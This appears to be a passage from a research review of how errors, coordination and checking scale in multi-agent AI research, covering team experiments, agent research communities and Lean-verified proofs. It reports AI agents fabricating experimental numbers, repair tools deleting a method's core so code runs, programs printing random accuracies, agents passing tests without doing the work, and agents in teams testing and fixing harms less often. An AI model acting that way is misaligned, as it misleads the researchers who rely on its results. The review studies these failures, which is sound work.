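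Wu and colleagues varied team size without measuring quality or running time. They assessed both separately, for a more structured kind of team with a coordinator and restricted communication. These teams produced work of competitive quality and used a similar number of tokens to other designs, but took longer. The results therefore suggest that coordination takes up a growing share of effort as loosely organised teams get larger, but they do not show how errors change with team size.

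### Mistakes that teams cause

Splitting up work can itself produce errors. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law with programming tasks that they had assigned in advance, and ran a second experiment in which the agents had to divide the same tasks among themselves. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, following a preprint in March.

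According to the preprint, teams with assigned tasks had a median speedup of 1.36 across all conditions. Teams that organised themselves had a median of 0.88, so the typical one took longer than a single agent. The agents coordinated poorly. Two would edit the same file at once and silently overwrite each other's changes, one would replace a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, or one would start on a function before anyone had written the code it needed.

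Self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests while working, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks were assigned. The models and the programming tasks were the same, so the difference comes from how the agents divided the work. In the shared-stock model, this means poor coordination raised the error rate, which is one way a larger group could make more mistakes per result without any individual agent getting worse.

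However, the agents found out about these mistakes before they finished, because every task came with tests that failed when something was wrong. The team lost only time and tokens. In research without such tests, an agent that used a teammate's outdated result might never find out.

Larger self-organised teams sent more messages, used more tokens, and spent more rounds communicating without finishing anything. But their speed showed no clear trend between one and five agents.

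Assigning tasks in advance avoided the conflicts but made agents wait longer. Teammates could not take over a slow agent's work, so the average agent waited 2.6 seconds per round for the slowest, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organised teams. The extra wait was small here. But Mieczkowski and colleagues could assign the tasks well because they had written them and knew which depended on which. A research manager often discovers such dependencies only when two projects conflict.

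Cemri and colleagues looked at a wider range of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), the catalogue that He and Yu cite. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, summarise the results. Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found that teams often did little better than single agents. People read through the records of what the agents had done and sorted the failures into 14 types, with a high level of agreement between readers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The types fall into three groups:

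- About 42% of failures came from the specification and design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop.
- About 37% came from misalignment between agents, for example when they made conflicting assumptions or failed to pass on information.
- About 21% came from checking and finishing the work, as when the wrong agent ended a task too early or the system accepted a result by the wrong criteria.

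The shares are based on where failures began, and better checking might have caught many of those that began with a vague instruction or a missing message. The shares also don't measure how much work each failure wasted, so they don't establish that coordination matters nearly twice as much as checking. They do show that errors and coordination costs, which are separate in theory, are hard to separate in practice. When one agent fails to tell another about a changed assumption, for example, the coordination failure produces a wrong answer.

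Cemri and colleagues found that rewording prompts or adjusting the communication protocol was not enough to fix the problems, and that the systems needed deeper changes to their structure.

### Whether teams check less

Skeptics need evidence that adding agents lowers the share of errors that get caught, and an experiment on safety offers some. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks that could cause harm. Single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher on safety. Agents in teams tested their work less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found.

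This resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. To see how much this mattered, the researchers compared runs that matched on whether the agents had tested for harm, discovered it and fixed it. Among these, the gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the three behaviours statistically account for about 84% of the difference. They may not have caused all of it, since runs in which agents test thoroughly could also be safer for other reasons.

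Making one agent the safety lead raised teams' scores by 26.4 points, to slightly above those of single agents. A group chat also brought checking back towards the single-agent pattern. A written safety document did not, although it made agents somewhat more cautious in their design decisions. Combining the document with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy and raised scores by 31.8 points.

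The experiment measured harm, and agents might be more or less careful about whether a research finding is true. It also compared one agent with a team, so it doesn't show whether a team of a hundred would check even less than a team of four. The catch rate might drop once, when an agent first has colleagues, and then stay level as the laboratory grows, or it might keep falling because each new colleague makes every agent a little less careful.

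It is also unclear how well this remedy scales, since one lead can oversee a small team but not thousands of agents. A laboratory could appoint a lead for every team, and the overhead per agent would stay constant. But it would still need someone to take responsibility for problems between teams, such as two projects relying on incompatible versions of the same result.

Results from newer models show that organised checking can also greatly improve a team's performance. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 8 of them (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). The phased system first explored different approaches, because agents left to themselves tended to stick to one line of reasoning. A team then checked each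 promising answer.

Agents working alone solved well under 45% of the problems, so Kim and colleagues' threshold would have predicted room for improvement here. But the gain from better organisation is larger than any in their web searches or office tasks. The phased system changed both how agents explored and how they checked, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the five additional problems it solved because of checking.

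## Simulated research communities of hundreds to thousands of agents

In a research community, unlike a team that disbands after one task, agents publish results that others use later, so false results can accumulate as they do in the shared-stock model. Researchers have built several such communities out of AI agents. Two had hundreds or thousands of members. Three others were much smaller but also kept shared papers or logs, and their designers looked more closely at what happened to errors.

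### One claim in Research City

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes the largest of these communities, Research City. About ten thousand agents have done research there, though fewer may have worked at any one time. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, which have lasting identities, belong to laboratories and propose projects. When a proposal wins funding, its investigator directs a group of about a hundred agents. The laboratories have filed about 150 proposals so far, and a few tens of these have become projects, so there are still few results that others could build on.

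A human "mayor" sets the supply of computing power and issues calls for proposals, but assigns no tasks. Three AI judges score each proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. Most checking of results happens after funding. Some investigators act as skeptics and propose to replicate or refute earlier work. They never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Their proposals compete with new research for the same computing power, so how much of it goes to checking depends on how highly the judges rate replications.

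The community's main result developed in five steps.

1. The mayor asked for better ways to pretrain language models and named no technique. The laboratories read the literature and converged on growth, which builds a model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch.
2. One laboratory measured a small gain. Its paper left open whether the small model's training should count towards the cost, and whether the gain came from the inherited weights or from the training schedule that growth requires. Another laboratory found that the verdict on compute depended on the accounting.
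3. The mayor wrote later calls around these papers. A laboratory with no part in the early work then proposed to rebuild the whole training pipeline and to charge the small model's training to the grown model.
4. This laboratory had assembled its training text anew, and its model trained from scratch scored quite differently from the earlier one. It therefore compared growth only with its own baseline. The grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower. The laboratory calculated that growth reached this quality with about 30% less compute. The advantage was more than twice as large as the first paper had found.
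5. Several laboratories that never exchanged messages tested the claim that growth wins under this stricter accounting, and they did not all reach the same answer. The mayor has opened a new call to settle the matter.

The rebuild was a stronger check than rerunning the first laboratory's code, because a flaw in the original data or pipeline would not have carried over. Luck in the random starting point is also unlikely to explain the result, since over three runs the grown model differed from the models trained from scratch by nearly a hundred times as much as those models differed from one another. Since the laboratories still disagree, either some of them are wrong or the saving depends on details that differ between them.

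The agents noticed the accounting problem without being told, which is evidence against the view that a large population just keeps building on a doubtful result. The correction still took several more training experiments and a person to write the later calls, and it is not finished. Until it is, a laboratory can either adopt growth and risk building on an error, or wait and lose time and compute.

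Another incident shows how agreement between laboratories can mislead. The rules kept the laboratories' identities separate, but all of them used the same computers. In one funded project, an agent saw another laboratory's experiment in the list of running jobs, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. A reader could have counted one measurement as two independent ones.

Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with an unorganised population or a centrally planned one on the same compute. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with investigators, review panels and reputations produced better findings than independent agents on an equal budget. Nobody knows whether the 30% saving is real, or whether ten thousand agents found it sooner than a hundred would have.

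### What a shared record adds

Studies of smaller communities include some of the missing comparisons. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave automated laboratories a server for sharing their papers. Each laboratory was a group of agents with roles such as PhD student and engineer. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the MATH-500 problems. One laboratory that read its own earlier papers raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2% over 40 papers. When it could not read them, accuracy levelled off at just under 74%.

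Three laboratories that shared a server reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory needed 23. If seven is the count for each laboratory, the three had written about 21 papers in total, so they were about three times as fast for about the same amount of work. That would correspond to a λ of about 1, though it comes from one run and one milestone. The benefit was much smaller by the end, when the three laboratories' best method scored 79.8%, only 1.6 points above the single laboratory's best. The three had spent $280 by then, and the single laboratory $92.

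Part of that final difference may be luck, because the three laboratories reported the best of 120 papers and the single laboratory reported the best of 40, all scored on the same 500 problems. If repeated tests of one method varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 40 equally good methods would look about 2.2 points better than it is, the best of 120 about 2.6 points, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9 points. Errors can therefore grow with the number of agents even if no agent becomes less careful, but this growth is slow, and a test on fresh problems exposes the error.

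Schmidgall and Moor ran tests of this kind on the single laboratory's best method. The method raised GPT-4o mini's scores on three other benchmarks by a relative 7% to 12%, so the discovery was not just luck. But the average gain across five models and four benchmarks was only 3.3%, and the method slightly lowered the models' average score on graduate-level science questions. An agent that read only the original paper would have overestimated the method.

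*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) separated the effect of sharing results from that of criticising them. The system normally has nine agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six run experiments, and three analyse the results and propose new experiments. The agents share a log of every experiment, lists of dead ends, and a "champion", the best program found so far, which they all try to improve. They also use a forum to criticise proposals before using compute on them.

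The table compares the full system with a version in which agents kept the shared record but could not comment on each other's work, and a version in which they shared nothing. Higher numbers are better except in the last row.

| Task | Record and criticism | Record only | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
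| Inferring communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Training a small language model (loss) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on all four tasks, but on the two drug tasks, agents that shared results without criticism did worse than agents that shared nothing. Errors spreading between agents could explain this, as could agents crowding into one poor line of research. Chance may also have contributed. The comparison still suggests that the value of a shared record depends on what agents do to question it.

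### False results in circulation

Many failures in these communities were too obvious to spread. In AgentRxiv, a large percentage of experiments had bugs so serious that accuracy fell to about zero. These experiments wasted effort, but no other laboratory would have adopted their methods.

Some failures were dangerous because they looked like successes. When code crashed, a repair tool sometimes deleted the central part of the method to remove the error. Some programs then printed realistic accuracies generated at random. In other cases the experiment failed and the agent invented plausible numbers for the paper. An AI judge scored the drafts and kept the best ones. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that this made the problem worse, because it probably favoured papers that claimed higher accuracy. A check that favours higher claimed accuracy in this way raises the share of papers with false results.

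People inspected each program's code and output before Schmidgall and Moor reported its accuracy, so invented results should not have inflated the published scores. But the other laboratories could read a paper as soon as an agent uploaded it, and Schmidgall and Moor don't trace how often a laboratory built on a paper with false results. The scores come from results that people had checked, and checking by hand would be hard to extend to thousands of agents.

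Gao and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem automatically. A program's score varies with the random seed, so a useless change can look like an improvement. If the changed program becomes the champion, every agent builds on it, and every later change has to beat a score that was partly luck. The researchers call this champion pollution. Their rule accepts an apparent gain immediately only if it exceeds two standard deviations of the noise. A smaller gain must appear again with a second seed.

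The rule keeps out most harmful changes but lets many useless ones through. If the champion's recorded score is accurate, a change that makes no real difference passes about 26% of the time, compared with 50% if agents accepted every apparent gain. A change that makes the program worse by one standard deviation passes about 2.6% of the time instead of 16%. The rule requires an extra run for each borderline case. That run takes only five minutes in the language-model task, but repeating a frontier training run with another seed would cost as much as the original.

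The third small community, Station, had no automatic score. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran six agents at a time, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When an agent left, a successor could inherit its private notes. Agents submitted papers to a shared archive, and an AI reviewer decided which to accept. The agents investigated the research questions of three recent machine-learning papers without seeing the findings. Their final reports recovered 62.7% of those findings on average, compared with 14% to 21% for other automated systems given similar experiment time.

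That score counts the true findings that the agents recovered and does not subtract false ones, so it does not measure what share of their findings were false. The agents recovered 61.2% of the true findings in the first third of the run and only 1.5 percentage points more in the rest. Du and Chung observed that the missing findings often required agents to build on earlier discoveries and develop deeper explanations. Agents tended to choose easier questions instead, which is a failure of research judgement more than an accumulation of errors.

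Two other projects in Station show what happened to particular claims. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another model through unrelated training data, such as lists of digits. The agents used LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and found that the trait transferred best when the matrices had an intermediate size, or "rank". They explained this pattern and also found that training only the early layers restored transfer at a high rank, where it had failed.

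Human researchers had independently reported the same pattern. Another researcher later found that it disappears if one tunes the learning rate separately for each rank and uses enough data. The agents' measurements may have been correct, but the general claim was wrong, and the agents had built further work on it. Agreement with the human paper would have made the claim look more secure than it was.

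The later work still had some value. Du and Chung repeated the early-layer experiment with five animals and two ranks, and the trait became stronger every time. At rank 128, for example, the preference for cats rose from 4% to 30%. It is unclear how much of this benefit would remain with better learning rates. A false premise had led to a result that held up, at least in the conditions tested, and the strictest version of the shared-stock model doesn't allow for that.

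In the other project, the agents looked for ways to stop models that interpret images from describing things that are not there. They halved the output of part of the last two layers, and the number of correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. When Du and Chung tested the same model on 1,000 other examples, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, from 88.4% to 89.2%. The first 40 examples may have been harder, and one of the other three models gained 12.7 points, so the method seems to work. But an agent that used the first estimate to choose between methods could easily have chosen badly. In both projects, the correction came from outside the community of agents.

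### Reading a paper and running its code

The second large community had 936 agents in 35 laboratories and worked for twelve weeks under human operators. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), the most detailed commentary, reports that the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about language models small enough for others to repeat the experiments. When agents recomputed headline findings from saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Agents that refereed only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor that read the code of three submissions found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. The agents also misread null results, in which an experiment finds no statistically significant effect. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated it as proof that there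 was no effect.

On Maier's figures, text refereeing was almost useless as a filter. Suppose half of all drafts are broken and an editor rejects each one that draws the objection. The editor would reject 69% of the broken drafts but also 63% of the corrected ones, and 45% of the accepted drafts would still be broken. The agents' own journal handled 1,408 reviews for about $53, so cost was not the problem. Testing the objections was more informative. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data, and the headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 cases where the criticism was major.

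Misread null results could be particularly hard to correct, because agents that wrongly believe a method does not work have a reason never to try it again. When agents wrongly believe that a method works, others will try it and may discover the mistake. A shared list of dead ends would spread a misread null result to every agent. Gao and colleagues' system lets agents reopen a rejected range if they explain what is different this time, but simply repeating the test with more data might not qualify.

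Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) gives a more favourable summary, reporting that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research, though much less novel. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage in the blinded comparison came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones. AI judges scored only the text, so the comparison also has some of the weakness of text refereeing.

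The community had grown from one laboratory to five and then to 35. The operators, topics and working methods changed too, so the apparent decline from the first laboratory to the rest may not be due to size. Maier also notes that chains of citations were no longer than expected by chance. If agents seldom built long chains, errors had little opportunity to multiply in this experiment, whatever the catch rate was.

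Other designers are trying to make the number of checks grow with the number of agents. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes MoltJournal, where agents can earn the right to publish only by writing adequate reviews. This rule keeps reviews in proportion to papers, so the checking overhead per paper should stay roughly constant. MoltJournal also draws its review panels from different model families where possible, which may make reviewers less likely to miss the same errors.

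### The missing scaling curve

None of these projects measured how progress changes from tens of agents to thousands. Research City and Station did not vary the number of agents while keeping everything else fixed. AgentRxiv compared one laboratory with three. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described agents searching data from millions of brain cells in parallel. The project aimed to give scientists promising leads and did not test what happens when agents build on one another's conclusions for a long time.

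Gao and colleagues come closest, having tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 on three tasks. Earlier controlled experiments used teams of up to nine.

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a virus protein's binding (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
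| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest team was never the best, and on the virus task each increase in team size made the result worse. As in the earlier experiments on fixed budgets, compute for experiments did not grow with the team, so these results are not evidence of a ceiling on research speed. The mix of experimenters and analysts also changed with team size. Gao and colleagues project that nine agents could finish the language-model task about three times as fast as two. Their projected times match the number of experiments divided by the number of agents, so the projection mostly rests on the assumption that agents work in parallel without delay.

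In the language-model runs, the team of 14 accepted 15 changes in 50 experiments, a higher rate than any smaller team, but finished with the worst model. Its average accepted change improved the score by about 0.0011, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues consider possible noise. The team of four accepted only 7 changes in 38 experiments, with an average gain of 0.0029. Champion pollution could explain this difference, but so could a series of small, real improvements in a run that had not found the big ones, and a single run with 14 agents is not enough to tell which.

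An experiment could produce the missing curve by running populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of one model. Each agent would have the same tools, tokens and chip capacity at every population size, so total compute would grow with the population. The experiment would extend Trammell's proposal by making agents rely on one another's reports. The organisers would also need to know which reports are true. To do this, they could run many training experiments on small models in advance and hide the results from the agents.

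Each population would work under two conditions. In the first, agents would do all their own checking. In the second, the organisers would use the hidden answers to remove each false result before anyone could build on it, so agents would not need to check. The organisers would measure how long the population takes under each condition to reach a fixed score on a final test that no agent has seen. Duplicated work, coordination and sequential steps would slow research under both conditions, so the difference in time should be the delay caused by errors, including the time spent catching them.

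The table shows the predicted speed of self-checking agents under each version of the claim about errors, as a share of the speed with perfect checking. It uses the same illustrative values as before, with λ at 0.5 when there are no errors.

| Agents | Half of output lost | λ falls to 0.4 | Ceiling at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 79% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
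| 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 60% |

A constant loss gives a flat line, and a lower λ gives a steady decline. A ceiling at this height would show up only at the largest population, so an experiment that stopped at 1,000 agents could miss it. Each population size would need several runs, because one unlucky early decision can affect everything that follows.

The runs must also be long, because in the shared-stock model errors can stay rare for many rounds before they take over. A test where each agent writes two or three papers would reveal little, and about 30 generations of results would be safer. The organisers could also plant false results, including some that every copy of the AI model tends to miss, and record how many agents use each one before somebody catches it. If the catch rate fell as the population grew, that would directly support the stronger claims about errors.

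To trace a planted error through the papers that rely on it, rather than guess from citations, researchers need a record of what each result depends on. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suitable format for networks of research agents. The format links every piece of work to the agent that produced it, its sources and the outcome of any audit.

The experiment would be expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it. At AgentRxiv's average cost of $3.11 per paper, having every agent write 30 papers at all four community sizes would cost about $1 million. Running this three times under both conditions would cost about $6 million. The cost would be higher if the papers involved training models or the agents used current frontier models.

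The curve might look different where tests are harder to run. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Tests on the largest AI models are closer to those in biomedical research. Organisers could imitate these conditions by delaying experiment results and limiting how many experiments the agents can run.

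## Mathematics and software, where machines can check the work

Mathematics is a good test of whether errors limit large groups of agents, because a computer can reject an invalid proof without anyone judging the argument. If large groups still achieve less in mathematics than forecasters expect, the cause must be duplicated work, coordination or the difficulty of the problems.

### How a proof checker works

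Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics and checking proofs. The author, human or AI, first states the theorem in Lean's formal language, where every term has an exact definition. The author then writes a proof and can use search programs to fill in routine steps. Lean converts the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

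Suppose an agent has proved that x² is greater than x whenever x is greater than 1, and then applies this to a number that might not be greater than 1. Lean's kernel will reject the argument unless the agent proves that the number is greater than 1, no matter how many other agents found the argument convincing. An author can still leave a gap by writing the keyword "sorry" or adding an unproved axiom, but Lean can list both, so a reviewer can find these gaps without reading the proof.

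Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, other agents can use it without rereading its proof. This amounts to a catch rate of practically 100% in the shared-stock model, so false results cannot multiply, however many agents contribute. Very long proofs depend on this checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). If each line of an unchecked proof that long had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the whole proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts.

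### Large and small groups of agents

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the best-known case of a very large group of AI agents producing a machine-checked proof. It shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents worked and reports a proof about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

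Two other results came from Anthropic models. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used one to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes the run. In December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem with a five-page counterexample, a bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no smaller nonzero closed subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports how Anthropic found and checked the counterexample.

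The table also includes two proofs by small teams that Liu describes. Danus and Pharos organise agents like a research group, with a leader that assigns problems to workers.

| Result | Agents | Time to find the proof | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 at once | 88 hours | Lean, after 17 more hours |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | Lean |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | several, exact number unknown | third day of the run | Lean and human experts |
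| Invariant subspace | an internal model, number of copies unknown | unknown | proof checkers and Anthropic's researchers |
| Tangent classes of matroids (Danus) | 7 workers | about 5 days | AI verifier |
| Rational curves on algebraic varieties (Pharos) | 7 workers | 20 hours | AI verifier |

The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against a low limit on the number of useful agents. OpenAI describes the work in Lean as a separate step after the agents had found their proof, so mistakes could spread among the agents for more than three days before that check. The group still reached a correct result. The agents also wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so unless the messages were very long, they used only a small part of their output to communicate.

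People helped direct the work, however. OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used the company's coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. Nobody has published a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem, so λ can't be estimated from this result.

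The small teams wasted a lot of work for reasons other than error. Danus established 3,157 intermediate facts in the matroid project but used only 499. Pharos established 273 and used 4. Most of the rest were probably true, but they belonged to approaches that did not lead to the final proof. Some of this exploration is unavoidable, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Danus still succeeded where a single GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress and three runs of a simpler system failed, but Danus also used far more computing.

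### What machine checking costs

Until recently, formal proofs took too much labour for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. Assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long, he calculates that people would have needed about 133,000 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, which OpenAI's model formalised in 17 hours.

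Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude, but he compares hours of human labour with the running time of an unknown number of agents. A reader of his post estimated that the computing for the formalisation cost one or two million dollars, about a tenth of what it would have cost to pay people to do it.

The search was also expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. If the reader's estimate is right, checking cost between 15% and 31% as much as finding the proof, so a given budget could buy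 13% to 24% fewer proofs. This moderate overhead is the kind that lowers δ, and nothing about it suggests that the percentage would rise with more agents.

### What a verified proof leaves open

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one the author meant. In November, OpenAI posted a preprint showing that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the work needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says he had not expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

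As Torres points out, the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division. An older theorem by Volker Strassen probably closes the gap, since it shows that division hardly helps with this kind of calculation in the usual number systems. But Lean didn't check that step, so someone has to notice the gap and fill it.

Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that PSI reduced this risk by formalising the original conjecture as well as its own theorem. A reader then has to compare only one short statement with the 2009 paper that posed the problem. Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he announced it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing it anyway: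 Lean accepted it, and human experts had gone through and understood it. In 2019 he had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

A proof of a correct formal statement can still settle a less interesting question. OpenAI's proof covers an official version of the Navier–Stokes prize problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid. Liu considers the version without that force much harder and more interesting. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof of the version without the force in November, with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

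The written paper may also differ from the proof that Lean checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two for OpenAI's result. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version requires five, so it proves less. Another estimate has a different form and a different proof in Lean.

In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted the new proof, but this did not show the user whether the original was correct.

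Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's theorem is correct and don't say that its written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters for later work because an agent that takes the stronger estimate from the paper is using a claim that Lean never checked. A laboratory could avoid this by letting agents build only on lemmas imported from the Lean files, which they can rely on.

A proof can also be correct without anybody understanding it. Alpöge released his proof as Lean code with a short explanatory note. His method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres describes GRH Polymath, a project that three mathematicians proposed on Terence Tao's blog four days after the release. They want to coordinate work to check the proof, simplify it, write a version that people can read, organise the related literature and study any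 new mathematics in the proof.

Other researchers can use the theorem without waiting for that work, but they may miss what else the method can do. In one of Liu's examples, an AI system took about five hours to disprove a conjecture about certain polynomials. It did not generalise its construction or notice that this was relevant to a second conjecture. The human authors generalised it, saw the connection, and disproved both conjectures. More agents might have found the connection, but only if one of them had been looking for it.

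### When the checker is a language model

Agents do most of their mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, where the checker is usually another language model. In Danus, a new copy of the verifier judges each claim without seeing how a worker arrived at it. Accepted claims go into a shared "fact graph", which records what each fact depends on. If someone later finds an error, Danus removes the false fact and everything that depends on it.

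Liu reports that this verifier sometimes accepted false claims. He warns that when a system produces many more claims and its verifier is weak, false lemmas pile up in the graph and ruin the run. The shared-stock model describes this process, and the matroid project gives a realistic value for one of the model's parameters, the number of inputs per fact. The project's 3,157 facts had 8,616 links between them, an average of 2.7 inputs per fact. With an error rate of 5%, keeping errors under control in the model requires a catch rate of about 72%.

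Liu and colleagues built a stricter checker, OSVerify, in which one agent looks for possible errors and another decides whether each is real. They tested it with weak models to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones.

| Method | University competition problems | Hard2Verify benchmark | Research-level problems |
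|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judges | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 83% | 62% |

On the research-level problems, even the best method scores below 72%. Stronger models should do better, but they still miss errors. Twelve rounds of checks by three leading systems found nothing wrong with a draft proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. OSVerify, a better checking method, then found an error in the proof using an older model.

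Many of the errors that get through don't change a paper's main conclusions. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, and later checks may find more.

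### Software tests and code review

Programmers have long used automatic tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. Tests catch crashes, changes that break existing features and wrong answers in the cases they cover, but they can't cover every case. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

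Tests also miss errors that their author did not think of. Torres summarises two examples from Carlisle Rainey, a political scientist. In one, a researcher specified a normal distribution with a variance of 2, but the software treated the 2 as a standard deviation, which made the distribution 41% wider than intended. In the other, a program differed from the algorithm its authors had described. Both programs could run without any sign of trouble. Rainey thinks coding agents would catch such errors, which human reviewers routinely miss.

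An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. In AgentRxiv, a repair tool deleted the central method from some programs, which would still have passed a test that checked only whether they ran.

Formal verification can give software the same guarantee as a mathematical proof. In the project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, AI models added about 56 machine-checked items a day. A person spending 15 minutes on each would have needed 14 hours a day to review them. But somebody must first write a specification of exactly what the program should do. Another reader of Cook's post argued that the difficult human work therefore moves to the specification, although proofs that take less effort also make it easier to revise a specification and try again.

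Most code has no such specification, so people still have to judge whether it does what they want. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets coding agents do research in mathematics and machine learning. It can run automatic checks after every edit, and its longest session lasted more than 20 hours without human intervention. Zimmer and colleagues consider verification only partly solved, and say that high certainty requires rigorous review by the researcher. If reviewing one such session took four hours, a person working eight hours a day could review only two a day, however many the laboratory could run.

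AI reviewers could ease this limit but not yet remove it. In Song's experiment, even the combined reviews of two companies' models missed over 40% of the planted errors. A laboratory can accept a lower catch rate for code it can easily replace, because users will report many of the remaining faults. Faults in the code that evaluates experiments are more dangerous, because they can make a bad method look good without breaking anything.

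### More papers than reviewers can handle

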